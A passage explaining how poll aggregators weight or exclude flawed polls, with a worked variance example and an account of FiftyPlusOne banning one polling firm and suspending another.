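Finally, examining a poll's method is worthwhile only if the aggregator can act on the criticism. If a fault moves the lead by a known amount, the aggregator can subtract that amount. If it adds error in an unknown direction, the aggregator should give the poll less weight, but often not much less. In the earlier invented example, house effects and sampling error gave each poll a variance of 14.2 around the shared error. A fault that adds a typical error of 3 points raises this to 23.2. The poll's ideal weight then falls to 14.2/23.2, or about 61% of what it was, so dropping the poll entirely would waste information.

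Excluding a poll makes sense when its result may contain no information about voters, or when nobody can establish where it came from. FiftyPlusOne says its models can allow for inaccurate pollsters, but firms have to convince it that they are real. It permanently banned The Public Sentiment Institute and removed its polls. It suspended Patriot Polling, which had not answered questions about possible undisclosed work for campaigns. It kept Patriot Polling's old polls but marked them as partisan, so that its model could adjust for their likely lean.
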